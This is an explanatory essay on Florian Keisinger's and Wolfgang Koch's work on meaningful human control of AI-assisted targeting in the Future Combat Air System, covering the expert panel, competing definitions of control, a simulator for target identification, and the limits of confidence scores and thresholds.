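# Florian Keisinger on meaningful human control over AI in the Future Combat Air System

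## Keisinger, the Future Combat Air System and the expert panel of 2019

Florian Keisinger is a German historian who for several years ran Airbus's campaign for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a plan by Germany, France and Spain for a new fighter, accompanying drones and a shared data network. In 2019 he helped found a panel of experts on the responsible use of technology in FCAS, and he later co-wrote papers on how people could remain answerable for its weapons. The question is what a person must still understand and do for a decision to count as their own if software finds the targets, sorts them and recommends an attack. Keisinger has rarely written about this alone, and his usual co-author is Wolfgang Koch, a physicist and computer scientist who is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication, information processing and ergonomics.

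Keisinger held several public-sector posts, joined Airbus in 2013 and took charge of the FCAS campaign in 2018, according to his biography on the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* page. He is neither an engineer nor a soldier. In May 2025 he became chief executive of ZDS, the association of German seaport operators, as its then president, Angela Titzrath, wrote in ZDS's *Jahresbericht 2024/2025* (2025). The lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), still listed him as a ZDS representative in June 2026. He must have left Airbus between the end of March 2023, when he attended a panel meeting under his Airbus title, and his move to ZDS.

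Keisinger's background as a historian shows in how he talks about technology. He told the shipping magazine Schiff&Hafen (2025), in a discussion of change in the docks, that what first looks like a great disruption mostly turns out in hindsight to be part of a longer continuity. In *The illusion of clean high-tech warfare*, Keisinger (2025) warned that new technologies make wars deadlier, and he thinks the debate about military AI neglects this history. The warning is notable because he once promoted a combat aircraft for a living, though he had stopped by the time he published it.

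### A fighter, its drones and a network

FCAS was always meant to be a group of connected aircraft, which engineers call a "system of systems". In the design that Fraunhofer FKIE described when it announced the panel, a new-generation crewed fighter works with uncrewed aircraft, called "remote carriers", that can scout, jam enemy radar, act as decoys or strike. A network called the combat cloud gathers data from all of them in real time, uses AI to help combine it and sends the result back out. Older aircraft could join after an upgrade.

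Suppose a remote carrier well ahead of the fighter picks up a radar signal. A second remote carrier has an infrared image of a vehicle near the same spot, and an allied surveillance aircraft saw something there ten minutes ago. With only a handful of sensors, the crew could work out whether these are three objects or one, and what was detected. One or two people in a cockpit can't do this with dozens of sensors, so software merges the reports and shows them a single labeled symbol on a map.

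Speed also pushes designers towards automation. Two aircraft flying at each other at 300 metres a second each, about the speed of sound at altitude, close a gap of 100 kilometres in under three minutes. A missile at four times that speed covers 60 kilometres in 50 seconds. In that time a crew has to work out whose aircraft the other one is, whether their orders allow them to shoot, and which of their own aircraft should do it. An opponent who has automated more of this work gains seconds. Any serious enemy will also try to jam the radio links, and a remote carrier that can do nothing without a signal from the fighter becomes useless when it is most needed. This tempts designers to build more autonomy into the drone.

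All this supports automating the flying and the sorting and sharing of data, but it does not yet justify letting a machine decide to fire. Separating these tasks from the decision to fire is harder than it seems, because a machine that sorts the data also determines what the crew sees.

### The programme in late 2026

Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported for Reuters that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed in June 2026 to scrap the joint Franco-German fighter at the centre of the plan after months of deadlock. The project was priced at about €100 billion. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation had quarrelled over who would control the work and what the aircraft should be able to do. Euronews' *France and Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*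 (2026) also attributed the cancellation to the companies' failure to agree. The governments wanted different aircraft, too. Merz said that Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and openly wondered whether a new crewed fighter made sense for the German air force at all.

Whether FCAS still exists depends partly on what the name covers. A European source told Rinke that the parts outside the fighter, such as the combat cloud, would keep the name, a compromise Rinke judged mainly symbolic. Linnemann (2026) wrote in October, in *Schweden oder Briten*, that the fighter and FCAS had both failed. Funding is the more practical question, as the existing contracts run out in 2026. Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the German and Spanish firms wanted public funding to continue.

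Germany is looking for other partners. It could develop a new aircraft with Sweden and Spain, or join the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, which is much further along. An internal paper from the German defence ministry reportedly favours the Swedish option. Linnemann stressed, however, that the government had decided nothing and that nobody could promise Airbus would get on better with Sweden's Saab than with Dassault. In late November, Wolf (2026) reported in *Taurus Neo* that Germany, Spain and Sweden were preparing to buy a cruise missile together, and that the cooperation might extend to a combat aircraft.

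Keisinger and his co-authors wrote about a system that nobody will now build in the form they knew, but this probably hurts their argument less than one might expect. The hard questions about human control came from the drones and the network, and every option now open to Germany is likely to include both. A decision to do without a crewed fighter would matter more, since it would remove the person in the cockpit and leave control to people much further away.

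### Targets, orders and loops

Air forces commonly break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing that something is there, and fixing means establishing where it is and, as far as possible, what it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. In the "target" step, somebody chooses a weapon, weighs the likely harm to civilians and gets approval. Engaging is the attack itself, and assessing means checking what the attack did, which may start the sequence again. The order matters for the argument about AI because a mistake in one step affects the steps after it. If software labels a bus as a missile launcher at the second step, even a conscientious officer at the fourth may approve an attack on it.

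Approval depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and how a force may use its weapons. These rules must stay within the law of war and are often stricter. A commander might, for instance, forbid attacks within a certain distance of a hospital, or require two independent kinds of identification before anybody fires. Some rules, such as a minimum distance, are easy to put into software because they can be expressed as numbers. Others, such as a duty to spare people who are trying to surrender, require judgement about a situation that the programmers never saw.

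People who debate autonomous weapons usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person decides and acts. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene. One aircraft can combine all three by tracking objects with nobody watching, steering itself under supervision and waiting for a person before it releases a weapon. One therefore has to ask whether a human is in the loop for each step, rather than for a system like FCAS as a whole.

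A worse problem with the labels is that an operator who has four seconds to accept a recommendation, and no means of checking it, still formally counts as in the loop. In a 2013 critique of British policy, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which gave critics a phrase for what such an operator lacks. The phrase soon caught on in the talks on autonomous weapons that states opened in Geneva in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Roughly, it requires people to keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force, but it does not specify how much is enough. This vagueness helped the phrase spread among governments that agree on little else, but it left engineers without a definite requirement to build to. Koch, Keisinger and their colleagues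 later tried to supply their own definitions.

### Who sat on the panel

The panel first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. According to the agenda reproduced on the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* page, Koch, Keisinger and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, technology entrepreneur and author, began by outlining the idea. Thomas Grohs, the chief engineer of FCAS at Airbus, explained the system, and a colonel from the defence ministry set out the customer's needs. The afternoon talks covered geopolitics, international law and ethics. Of the 21 people listed, five came from the defence ministry, three from Airbus, and one each from Germany's foreign ministry and foreign intelligence service.

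The public heard of the panel on 14 May 2020, when Koch and Keisinger moderated an online discussion among a disarmament diplomat, the general in charge of FCAS at the ministry, Grohs, two researchers and a theologian. More people joined over the following years. The deputy chief of the air force, Ansgar Rieks, came to several meetings. The think tanks included the European Council on Foreign Relations and the German Council on Foreign Relations, and the academics came from the Free University of Berlin, the Bundeswehr University Munich and ETH Zurich, among others. Foundations close to the Christian Democrats, the Greens and the Liberals also took part, as did the novelist Nora Bossong. The church participants were Ellen Ueberschär, a Protestant theologian, Hartwig von Schubert, a former military chaplain, and, on one occasion, the Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck.

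A typical programme combined talks on threats, law and engineering. In October 2020 the head of the foreign intelligence service spoke about the dangers of the world in 2040, the bishop about constructive ways to have a conflict, and Koch about whether a "man in the loop" was a usable design principle. From April 2021 every agenda included "ethics by design", the project that led to a working demonstrator.

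The founders promised two meetings a year and public minutes. They largely kept their promise on the minutes, which are on the website with agendas and lists of participants. The minutes rarely name the speaker, however, so they show what was discussed more clearly than who held which view. Meetings were less frequent than promised. The FCAS Forum records six working meetings in all, and only 2021 had two. Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, and members of the German parliament took part in the last one, in Berlin on 31 March 2023.

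Keisinger wrote in his statement for the panel that he wanted to give the debate a distinctly European dimension, and Fraunhofer FKIE announced that other partner nations would join later. As far as the published record shows, however, the panel that was supposed to shape this shared aircraft worked almost entirely among Germans. Spain's defence ministry sent a colonel in the autumn of 2021, but the published lists name nobody from the French government or Dassault.

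### How independent was it?

Fraunhofer FKIE called the panel independent, saying that its members took no payment and answered only to their conscience. That is credible for individual members such as Anja Dahlmann, Frank Sauer and Ueberschär, who did not depend on Airbus. Dahlmann and Sauer are arms-control researchers with their own reputations to protect, and Ueberschär said she joined because many areas of digitalisation lack any independent civic monitoring.

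Airbus and Fraunhofer set up the panel and chose whom to invite. Airbus was responsible for the whole system on the German side, and Fraunhofer's defence institutes had joined the FCAS industrial consortium. Grohs and Bruno Fichefeux, the head of FCAS at Airbus, were permanent members. Koch and Keisinger had a place near the start of every working meeting, and the panel's website named them as its contacts. This was awkward for Keisinger, because he helped to convene people who were to criticise FCAS while his job was to win support for it.

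The founders were fairly open about their interest. In the FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*, Neugebauer described trustworthy technology and human accountability as conditions for social acceptance and marketability. Hoke, then the head of Airbus Defence and Space, thought that a project lasting some 20 years would be hard to carry through without a public debate, and said that FCAS had to be exportable to cover its costs. The ethical concern could still be sincere, since a company can want people both to control a weapon and to accept it. But these interests made some conclusions unlikely from the outset, above all that nobody should build FCAS.

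The panel also had no formal power over the design. Its task was to define and propose ethical and legal "guard rails", and the announcement mentions no power to stop anything. Its members did have access to Grohs, who attended all six working meetings and wrote that he hoped to take from them guidelines he could apply in the technical work. Outside critics of weapons programmes seldom get to argue with the chief engineer while the design is still open. But Airbus and its customers would still decide what to do with the advice.

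## How meaningful human control was defined, 2020 to 2024

About half a year after the panel first met, Keisinger and Koch published *Defence and responsibility* in the April 2020 issue of Behörden Spiegel, a German newspaper for public officials. They held that responsibility is a more fundamental principle than having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", because people sometimes react too slowly or face more data than they can go through. In such cases, they argued, automated defence can be justifiable.

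They attached conditions to this. People must set the rules that the machine follows, and somebody must be able to judge whether those rules suit the mission and are ethically defensible. Users, such as pilots, must also know enough about the rules and their parameters to have grounds for trusting the system. These conditions demand more than having a human in the loop. An operator who blindly accepts recommendations fails them, while a ship's crew that switches on a missile defence which fires by itself might meet them, provided the crew knows what the system will shoot at and has checked that no airliner is due.

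In the article, Keisinger and Koch also made the stricter promise that FCAS would follow the German Military Aviation Strategy of 2016, which they took to mean that forces may use weapons only under the control of a human operator. In an undated text on the purpose of the panel, they went further and asked how to keep the system under an operator's full control "at all times and whatever the circumstances". This is hard to reconcile with the case for automation. If a defence has to be automated because people are too slow, nobody fully controls it during the seconds in which it works. The promise holds only if choosing the rules already counts as control. Keisinger and Koch evidently thought it does, since they wrote that people take part in an automated system by configuring it as well as by deciding to use it, but most readers of the promise would probably have expected more.

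Later in 2020, Keisinger and Koch wrote in the defence magazine Wehrtechnik that FCAS would be pointless without a high degree of automation, so the question was how an automated decision could remain a human one. The panel's joint article of November 2020, the FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, repeats this question almost word for word and carries the names of 18 members, including Keisinger, Dahlmann and Sauer. Both texts also include the question of which role must belong irrevocably to a human. Neither gives an answer, and the panel wrote only that ethicists and engineers would have to find one together.

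### When a rule set in advance counts as a decision

*Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a report written at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, described a kind of artillery shell that armies already use. The gun crew fires it towards a chosen area, where it releases two submunitions whose sensors look for anything that matches a stored target profile. Each submunition detonates if it finds a match and destroys itself if it doesn't. Nobody can call the submunitions back. People exercise their control beforehand, when they choose the area, restrict the profile to certain kinds of target, check the weather and calculate the trajectory.

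The officer in charge arguably decided to attack whatever vehicles the shell hits, because she had information about the area and little can change in the short time the submunitions spend searching it. But suppose a drone carries the same profile and searches a whole district for six hours. The officer who approved the profile does not know where or when the drone will strike, or who will be standing next to the target. She has decided much less, even though the profile is the same, because the facts she would have needed did not exist when she approved it. Musco Eklund reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross has this worry about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

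Limits on time and place can therefore make a rule more like a decision. The Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recommended such limits in SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers restrictions on target types and the environment of use, as well as human supervision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the AIV, a Dutch government advisory body, had likewise stressed the human decisions that come before deployment.

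The content of the rule also affects how much is left for the machine to decide. A fixed minimum distance leaves it nothing to weigh, but someone who writes "Fire only if the harm to civilians would not be excessive" has postponed the decision and left nearly all of it to the machine.

In 2020, Keisinger and Koch referred to rules defined by human beings, but they did not address the difficulty that nobody writes the rule a neural network uses to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. Engineers choose the training images, and training determines the network's settings. A pilot can usefully learn how often the network made mistakes in tests, but this does not explain the rule, and the error rate applies only to missions that resemble the tests.

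Governments and campaigners disagree about whether control before launch is enough. According to Musco Eklund, the United States thinks people can make the necessary legal assessments before they activate a weapon, and Sweden also accepts control before launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does not consider a weapon meaningfully controlled if people control only its initial deployment. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* listed the functions of concern as identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. The view Keisinger and Koch expressed in 2020 is closest to Sweden's.

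The best answer to their question is probably one of degree. A rule is a person's decision to the extent that they could foresee the cases it would apply to and had a say in whether to apply it that day. An engineer who set a threshold years ago has not decided on an attack, but a commander who checked it against that morning's pictures, for use in one valley for twenty minutes, has mostly done so.

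### The Airbus checklist

In April 2021 the panel discussed a first attempt to turn such ideas into engineering, a white paper by nine Airbus employees. Azzano, Boria and colleagues, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, introduced themselves as a group of engineers, although one of the nine was Keisinger. They picked out eight uses of AI:

- planning missions and replanning them in flight
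- detecting, recognising and identifying targets
- assembling a picture of the overall situation
- steering swarms of aircraft
- assessing threats and aiming weapons
- detecting cyber attacks
- training operators
- cutting the cost of production and maintenance

The last three seemed fairly harmless to them, but they thought it impossible to sort the uses strictly into acceptable and unacceptable, because the uses depend on one another. For example, the picture of the situation goes to the crew's displays, but automated functions such as the mission planner can also read it directly. If the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the error could change a flight plan before anybody has checked.

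For the ethics, the Airbus group used an existing checklist. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, including one from Airbus, had published it in 2019 with their guidelines for trustworthy AI. The first version had 131 questions in seven categories, and the experts issued a final version in 2020. The Airbus group tried the transparency and accountability categories on target recognition and found about 90% of the questions fully applicable.

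This result shows only that the questions make sense for a target-recognition system. It leaves open whether the answers for any such system would be good. The group's summary claimed "full applicability", although the group had examined only two of the 56 combinations of eight uses and seven categories.

They left five categories for later, including "human agency and oversight", the one closest to the subject. They knew how much it mattered, since they wrote that several of those involved in the debate saw meaningful human control as the most crucial factor. Engineers would understandably begin elsewhere, because they can document training data and draw up a chain of accountability without first settling who decides what, but that was what the panel most needed to know.

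Azzano and colleagues called for a human in or on the loop at "cardinal design points" in FCAS. This is sensible if it means that people need not watch everything as long as they control the points from which a mistake would spread furthest. The group did not say where these points are. Plausible candidates are when the software labels an object hostile, when it assigns a weapon, and when the weapon is released. The group did specify that people must be able to set limits in space and time for each mission, in line with the rules of engagement, and that users must understand how far they are accountable for every decision.

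Their list of unsolved problems is more useful than the checklist. Faster decisions could escalate a fight, because each side would fear losing its chance to act. Old-fashioned deception could fool a sophisticated algorithm, and politicians might give too much weight to an analysis because AI produced it. Several problems concern the drones: what an armed drone should do when it loses its data link, how to recover one that returns still armed, and how to handle an unplanned target.

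Losing the link to a drone is a good test of any definition of control. A drone that loses contact with its operator might fly home, circle and wait, or carry out an attack approved a few minutes earlier, and people must choose among these before take-off. Flying home would let an enemy end any mission by jamming the radio, while continuing the attack would mean that nobody could withdraw the approval if a bus drove up. Keeping a human in or on the loop doesn't help, because that person can no longer reach the drone. Azzano and colleagues also expected the various uses to drift "almost inevitably" towards more autonomy in sub-functions, which would create more of these choices.

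The panel was not convinced by the checklist. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), an unnamed participant objected that it was very generic, since it applied to Facebook as much as to autonomous driving, and that it could not yield any "ethics by design". The suggested remedy was to study each use in detail with the people concerned, including pilots, decide what role humans should play, and give the engineers the resulting requirements as standards. Someone also remarked that the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers, already had work of this kind on individual scenarios.

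The objection seems right. A general list can remind an engineer to ask whether the operator can override the system, but it cannot specify how many seconds the operator needs or what the screen should show. In fairness, the slides for the meeting, the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), described the work as an engineering viewpoint and an initial approach.

### Accountable responsibility

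Koch and Keisinger gave their fullest definition in *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?* (2024), a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a collection that grew out of a 2022 workshop held for the Dutch defence ministry. They wrote that meaningful human control should be understood more broadly than the loop terms suggest, and that "accountable responsibility" is the more fundamental notion. They thought that fully automated "effectors" on uncrewed aircraft may well be justifiable, and in certain situations even necessary. The term can include jammers, but the passage is about the use of weapons. They concluded that the design of the whole system must therefore guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible.

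They used "responsibility" to mean more than legal liability, which they considered insufficient in war. They traced the word to the courtroom, where a person must answer a judge's questions about their actions. On this account, someone is responsible for other people, answers to an authority, and must have taken on the duty freely. A machine can do none of this, so it can act neither responsibly nor irresponsibly.

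The contents of meaningful human control are in an endnote, which lists seven aspects "discussed in this context":

1. control of the context, meaning the area, duration, time and conditions of use
2. understanding of the system, including what it cannot do in the given circumstances
3. understanding of the environment, with proper training
4. predictability and reliability, also against an enemy who adapts
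5. human supervision and the ability to intervene
6. accountability of operators, teammates and commanders
7. ethics and human dignity, so that people keep the moral responsibility for decisions to use force

Musco Eklund had used the same seven headings, in the same order, to sort the definitions of the Red Cross, Article 36, the United States and others. Much of the endnote's wording matches her table. Azzano and colleagues cited her report, while Koch and Keisinger did not. The list is not quite consistent because it collects the demands of parties who disagree. Musco Eklund pointed out that a duty to keep weapons under control at all times would rule out the artillery shell described above, which hardly anyone objects to. She concluded that the concept was still too loosely defined to serve as the basis for regulation.

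Accountability is one of seven entries in this list and one of five in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which reviews proposals from 2013 to 2021. Koch and Keisinger rank it above the others.

Koch had already published most of the chapter's ideas on this point as sole author. In *FCAS*, Koch (2019) wrote about "cognitive machines" that extend human perception as tools extend muscle power, which became one of the chapter's main concepts. In December 2021, in an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's Tel Aviv office, he wrote that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable "if appropriately designed". He also called it misleading for official documents to demand that an operator be able to intervene immediately at all times. His example came from the Military Aviation Strategy of 2016, which he and Keisinger had cited as binding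 on FCAS twenty months earlier.

The phrase "accountable responsibility", the distinct "somebody" and the seven aspects followed in June 2022 in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch 2022), nearly word for word as in the later chapter. Koch was the sole author but thanked Keisinger for valuable contributions, so Keisinger may have had some part in these ideas. The idea both men demonstrably shared from the beginning is the one from April 2020, that responsibility comes before the loop.

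Keisinger's own views are hard to separate from his co-author's. The FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* page lists another opinion piece by the two of them, on responsibility as a design principle, but no interview with Keisinger alone. Writing by himself in 2025, Keisinger said that such systems exist to kill people, which is much blunter than "effectors". He signed the chapter as an Airbus employee. He gave up the FCAS campaign in 2023, but European Forum Alpbach's *Florian Keisinger* page for its 2024 programme still lists him at Airbus Defence and Space, as head of policy planning and speechwriter to the chief executive.

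### Responsible, but not in control

Suppose an air force makes a captain responsible for four armed drones. She did not choose the software's training data and has seen only a summary of its test results. Ten minutes into the flight, the enemy jams the link and one of the drones destroys an ambulance. The captain must answer for the attack, although nobody was in control. Naming a responsible person establishes who must explain an attack, but that person's control depends on what they could know and do before it.

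In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini observed that states at the Geneva talks agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but agree on nothing beyond that. A manufacturer could be comfortable with this principle, since it puts the blame on the captain rather than the product. Koch and Keisinger spread responsibility over research, development, certification, planning and combat. That is realistic, but it makes the distinct "somebody" who is responsible harder to identify when the fault lies in the training data.

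Koch and Keisinger have a good reply, because they define a responsible person as someone able to act freely. The captain was not, so an air force that merely puts her name on the form has not met the principle. They also turned the principle into tasks for engineers. The software must present a situation so that people can master it mentally and emotionally, and decision-makers must always have superior information and real options. Soldiers should not confirm a recommendation simply because they trust the system. Koch made a similar point in the Ethik und Militär interview *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*, saying that people can control a system this complex only if it supports their natural ability to perceive, act and decide.

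At the panel's meeting in April 2021, a participant warned that a pilot usually has three to five seconds to make a decision. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, the response was that designers should create more time by collecting and processing the information earlier.

Understood this way, accountable responsibility is a useful test of a design. The test is to identify the person who would have to answer for an attack, ask what she knew and what else she could have done, and change the system if the answer is "very little". This is better than asking whether she is in or on the loop. But the test works only because it makes control a condition of responsibility, so responsibility cannot replace control. Anyone who applies the test still has to use the other entries in the endnote to specify how much understanding, warning and power to intervene is enough.

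The test is also hard to reconcile with the fully automated weapons that Koch and Keisinger were prepared to accept, because nobody has superior information and real options once a drone is out of contact. They could repeat their 2020 answer that the person decided earlier, by setting the rules, the area and the time. That answer is convincing for an artillery shell but becomes less so with every hour a drone keeps searching, and they gave no way of telling when it no longer holds. The FCAS Forum's minutes of the panel's last working meeting, in March 2023, record an unattributed remark that responsible systems are possible if people are properly oriented and willing "to endure unavoidable errors". Only tests with people in front of a screen can show whether an operator would notice such an error in time.

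## Testing human control on a simulated targeting task, 2021 to 2024

In April 2021 the panel decided to build such a test, a simulator called the Ethical AI Demonstrator, in which a user looks for enemy air defences with the help of target-recognition software. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* announced that Airbus had contracted the institute and a Munich firm, Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, to develop it. Former fighter pilots were to help, and the first results were due by the end of 2021. Koch and Grohs's status report for the panel's March 2023 meeting, *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, listed version 1.0 for October 2022 and version 2.0 for March 2023. Keisinger's connection with the simulator is through the panel, which he ran with Koch, and a 2024 chapter in which the two explained the simulator's purpose. He is not among the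 seven developers who described the software in print.

They were looking for "meaningful authorization", a term Koch had used two years earlier. An operator who approves the use of a weapon should make a balanced and conscious decision, and engineers should be able to use the demonstrator to find out what technical support that requires. Meaningful authorization is narrower than meaningful human control because it concerns only the moment when a person approves something that software has prepared.

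### Looking for one kind of lorry

The target is the SA-22, a Russian air defence vehicle also known as the Pantsir. It is a heavy four-axle lorry carrying twelve missiles, two double-barrelled cannons and a radar. Its crew can pull a tarpaulin over the weapons, and many civilian and friendly army lorries look much like it. The United Arab Emirates mounts the system on German lorries. A classifier that has learned the wrong features may therefore mistake construction vehicles for SA-22s.

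The FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), a set of slides for the October meeting, sets the task around the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis, where the attackers want to destroy a power relay station. A drone with a camera circles overhead, well ahead of the main force. Two SA-22 batteries guard the station, and two more arrive during the simulation. Three companies of other enemy vehicles also pass through on the roads, making the batteries harder to pick out. The user has to assess as many marked objects as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down.

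In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Koch and Keisinger described the task roughly as follows:

1. The software marks candidates in the video and gives each a vehicle type and a confidence level, such as "SA22 (83%)".
2. The user opens a candidate and enlarges the image, in which the software highlights the parts it recognised, such as a cannon or a radar.
3. The user can see which sensor tipped the scales. A receiver on the drone might, for instance, have picked up radar signals from the same spot.
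4. The software checks those rules of engagement that can be expressed as fixed instructions, and the user confirms the check.
5. The user confirms the target, rejects it or asks for more information.

The working software seems to have been simpler than the 2021 mock-up. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes a synthetic video from an Airbus pilot-training simulator, an Airbus classifier, and three buttons for confirming, rejecting and investigating further. It mentions neither a second sensor nor a check of the rules of engagement, both of which were fields in the mock-up.

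Airbus supplied the classifier as a black box, so the developers had to explain its results without access to its inner workings. They used LIME, a standard method that hides different patches in many copies of an image and records how the classifier's score changes. LIME then estimates how much each patch contributed to the score and colours the image accordingly. If hiding the cannon makes the score drop sharply, the cannon is highlighted. This can reveal that a classifier is reacting to the road surface instead of the vehicle, but it can't establish whether the highlighted patch is a cannon or a crane, so the user still has to check the image.

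An earlier mock-up, which the FCAS Forum showed in April 2021, had buttons marked "Engage" and "Ignore". By October the buttons read "Confirm" and "Reject". This is an improvement, because confirming that a lorry is an SA-22 does not settle whether to attack it. As a result, however, the later versions test control over identification and leave out the weighing of civilian harm that follows.

No measured results appear to have been published. Koch and Keisinger wrote that users would do the task with and without AI for comparison, and the software collects users' reactions. But neither Osswald and colleagues nor the slides from March 2023 give figures for the classifier's accuracy or users' performance. According to the minutes published by the FCAS Forum (2021), a participant in the October 2021 meeting asked whether the tool reduces the error rate and whether it creates new errors. The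 nearest thing to an answer is a remark in the same minutes that the German air force considered it hopeless to recognise the target in this scenario without AI. That is a good reason to use the software, but it is also a little worrying, since the person who is supposed to check the software could not have found the target alone.

### Three to five seconds

The first sketch of the demonstrator gave the user 30 seconds. In April 2021, a speaker called this very unrealistic and warned that pilots usually have only three to five seconds, according to the FCAS Forum's minutes. Someone added that a pilot could hardly ever give events on the ground five minutes of undivided attention. The SA-22 air defence system is about as fast as the speaker's estimate, taking about four to six seconds from acquiring a target to launching a missile.

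The panel replied that earlier information would give the operator more time. That argument relies on satellites, surveillance aircraft and ground stations that can report before the drone arrives. The panel also expected flying the aircraft to no longer be the crew's main job, which would free some of their attention.

Suppose the software marks four lorries with the scores shown on the October slides (83%, 70%, 65% and 62%). Assume that a proper check takes eight seconds, two each for the enlarged image, the highlighted parts, the other sensors and the rules of engagement, so checking all four takes 32 seconds. An operator with five seconds can't finish checking the first, and if she divides her time equally, each lorry gets a little over one second. She will probably open the one with the highest score and accept or ignore the rest, so the software's ranking determines which lorry a human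 examines.

With a minute's warning, she can check all four candidates and have 28 seconds left, so the panel's reply works in this case. It works less well if the passing convoys add eight more candidates, because twelve checks take 96 seconds. The early information also goes out of date. In the panel's own scenario, only one of the four batteries stays where it is, and an SA-22 that stops can be ready to fire in about five minutes. An hour-old satellite picture helps with the battery that hasn't moved but may mislead her about the others.

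Using a drone does give the operator some extra time in another way. Because nobody is on board, she can keep checking and risk losing the drone, which she could not do if a pilot's life depended on her answer. She is under time pressure again when a crewed aircraft is following a few minutes behind.

Koch and Keisinger partly conceded the problem. In his 2022 paper, Koch wanted the operator to be able to query all the technical information relevant to the targeting decision. In their 2024 chapter, they asked for this only selectively and "in critical situations", and admitted that the approach has limits when there are too many objects or too little time. The demonstrator was expected to clarify what "critical" means when there are many targets close together, but as far as the published record shows, it has not yet done so.

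### Putting the law into numbers

The fourth step, checking the rules of engagement, depends on how much of the law a programmer can write as code. Koch and Keisinger, drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, thought that a large part of the rules for carrying out a mission could be translated this way. A no-fly zone is an easy case. They thought the same of the ban on attacking civilians, provided someone sets criteria and a threshold, such as a minimum probability for classifying a person as a combatant. Below the threshold, the system could not attack automatically. They excluded proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, because it requires someone to weigh values, for which they saw no technical solution.

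For the thresholds, they pointed to military reporting, where "possibly" already means under 30%, "likely" 30% to 90% and "probable" over 90%. These bands are too coarse for the demonstrator. Every score on the panel's slides, from 62% to 87%, counts as "likely", and so would a score of 31%. If the rule required "probable", the operator would have to reject all of them.

Telling soldiers from civilians is also harder than telling an SA-22 from a lorry. The October 2021 minutes record a reply that the AI only helped with classification and that discriminating between civilian and military targets was more difficult. A vehicle's type is visible from above unless a tarpaulin covers it, but whether a man beside the road is taking part in the fighting depends on what he is doing and why.

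Koch and Keisinger warned that such a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. A 98% threshold would allow this if the score were exactly right and every target only just passed, and a 90% threshold would allow ten. One participant in October 2021 said that an operator's choice rests on probability even without AI. But another observed that rules of engagement never state a percentage at which a soldier may confirm a target. The soldier has to be sure, and is legally responsible for the decision. A soldier who makes two mistakes in 100 attacks was at least trying to avoid each of them, whereas an official who sets the threshold at 98% has accepted both before knowing anything about the people involved. However, a stated threshold has the advantage that others can inspect it and demand a stricter one.

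The chapter proposes starting with software that handles the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person. The software might take over more as operators come to trust it. The panel had already encountered the problem of how to hand doubtful cases to humans in a meaningful way, as recorded in the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022). If the software keeps the clear cases, the operator receives only the hard ones, possibly with four seconds left.

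### Why most alarms can be false

The reasoning above takes the score of 83% at face value. Such a score is often misleading when the target is rare, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A drone surveys a district with 2,000 heavy lorries, of which 20 are SA-22s. Its classifier is good, marking 95% of the SA-22s and only 5% of the other lorries. That gives 19 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 16% of the 118 vehicles the operator sees marked are SA-22s. At eight seconds each, she needs almost 16 minutes to check them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about 20, which is still roughly one for every correct alarm.

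The score on the screen can hide this. Suppose the developers tuned the classifier on pictures, half of which showed SA-22s, and a score of 83% was right 83% of the time on those pictures. The odds that a vehicle with that score is an SA-22 would then be about five to one in favour. In the district there are 99 other lorries for every SA-22, which lowers the odds to about one to twenty, or a chance of just under 5%. Developers can correct for this if they know how rare the target is, but in a war they may have to guess. Osswald and colleagues did not report what mix of vehicles Airbus had used.

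A second sensor is probably the best remedy. If the drone's receiver detects the right radar signal from 17 of the 19 real SA-22s and mistakenly detects it from two of the 99 wrongly marked lorries, nearly 90% of the remaining candidates are genuine. The panel was considering this kind of data fusion from the start. The method fails if the enemy keeps the radar switched off, which leaves the operator with all 118 candidates.

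### Hälterlein and Weber's criticism

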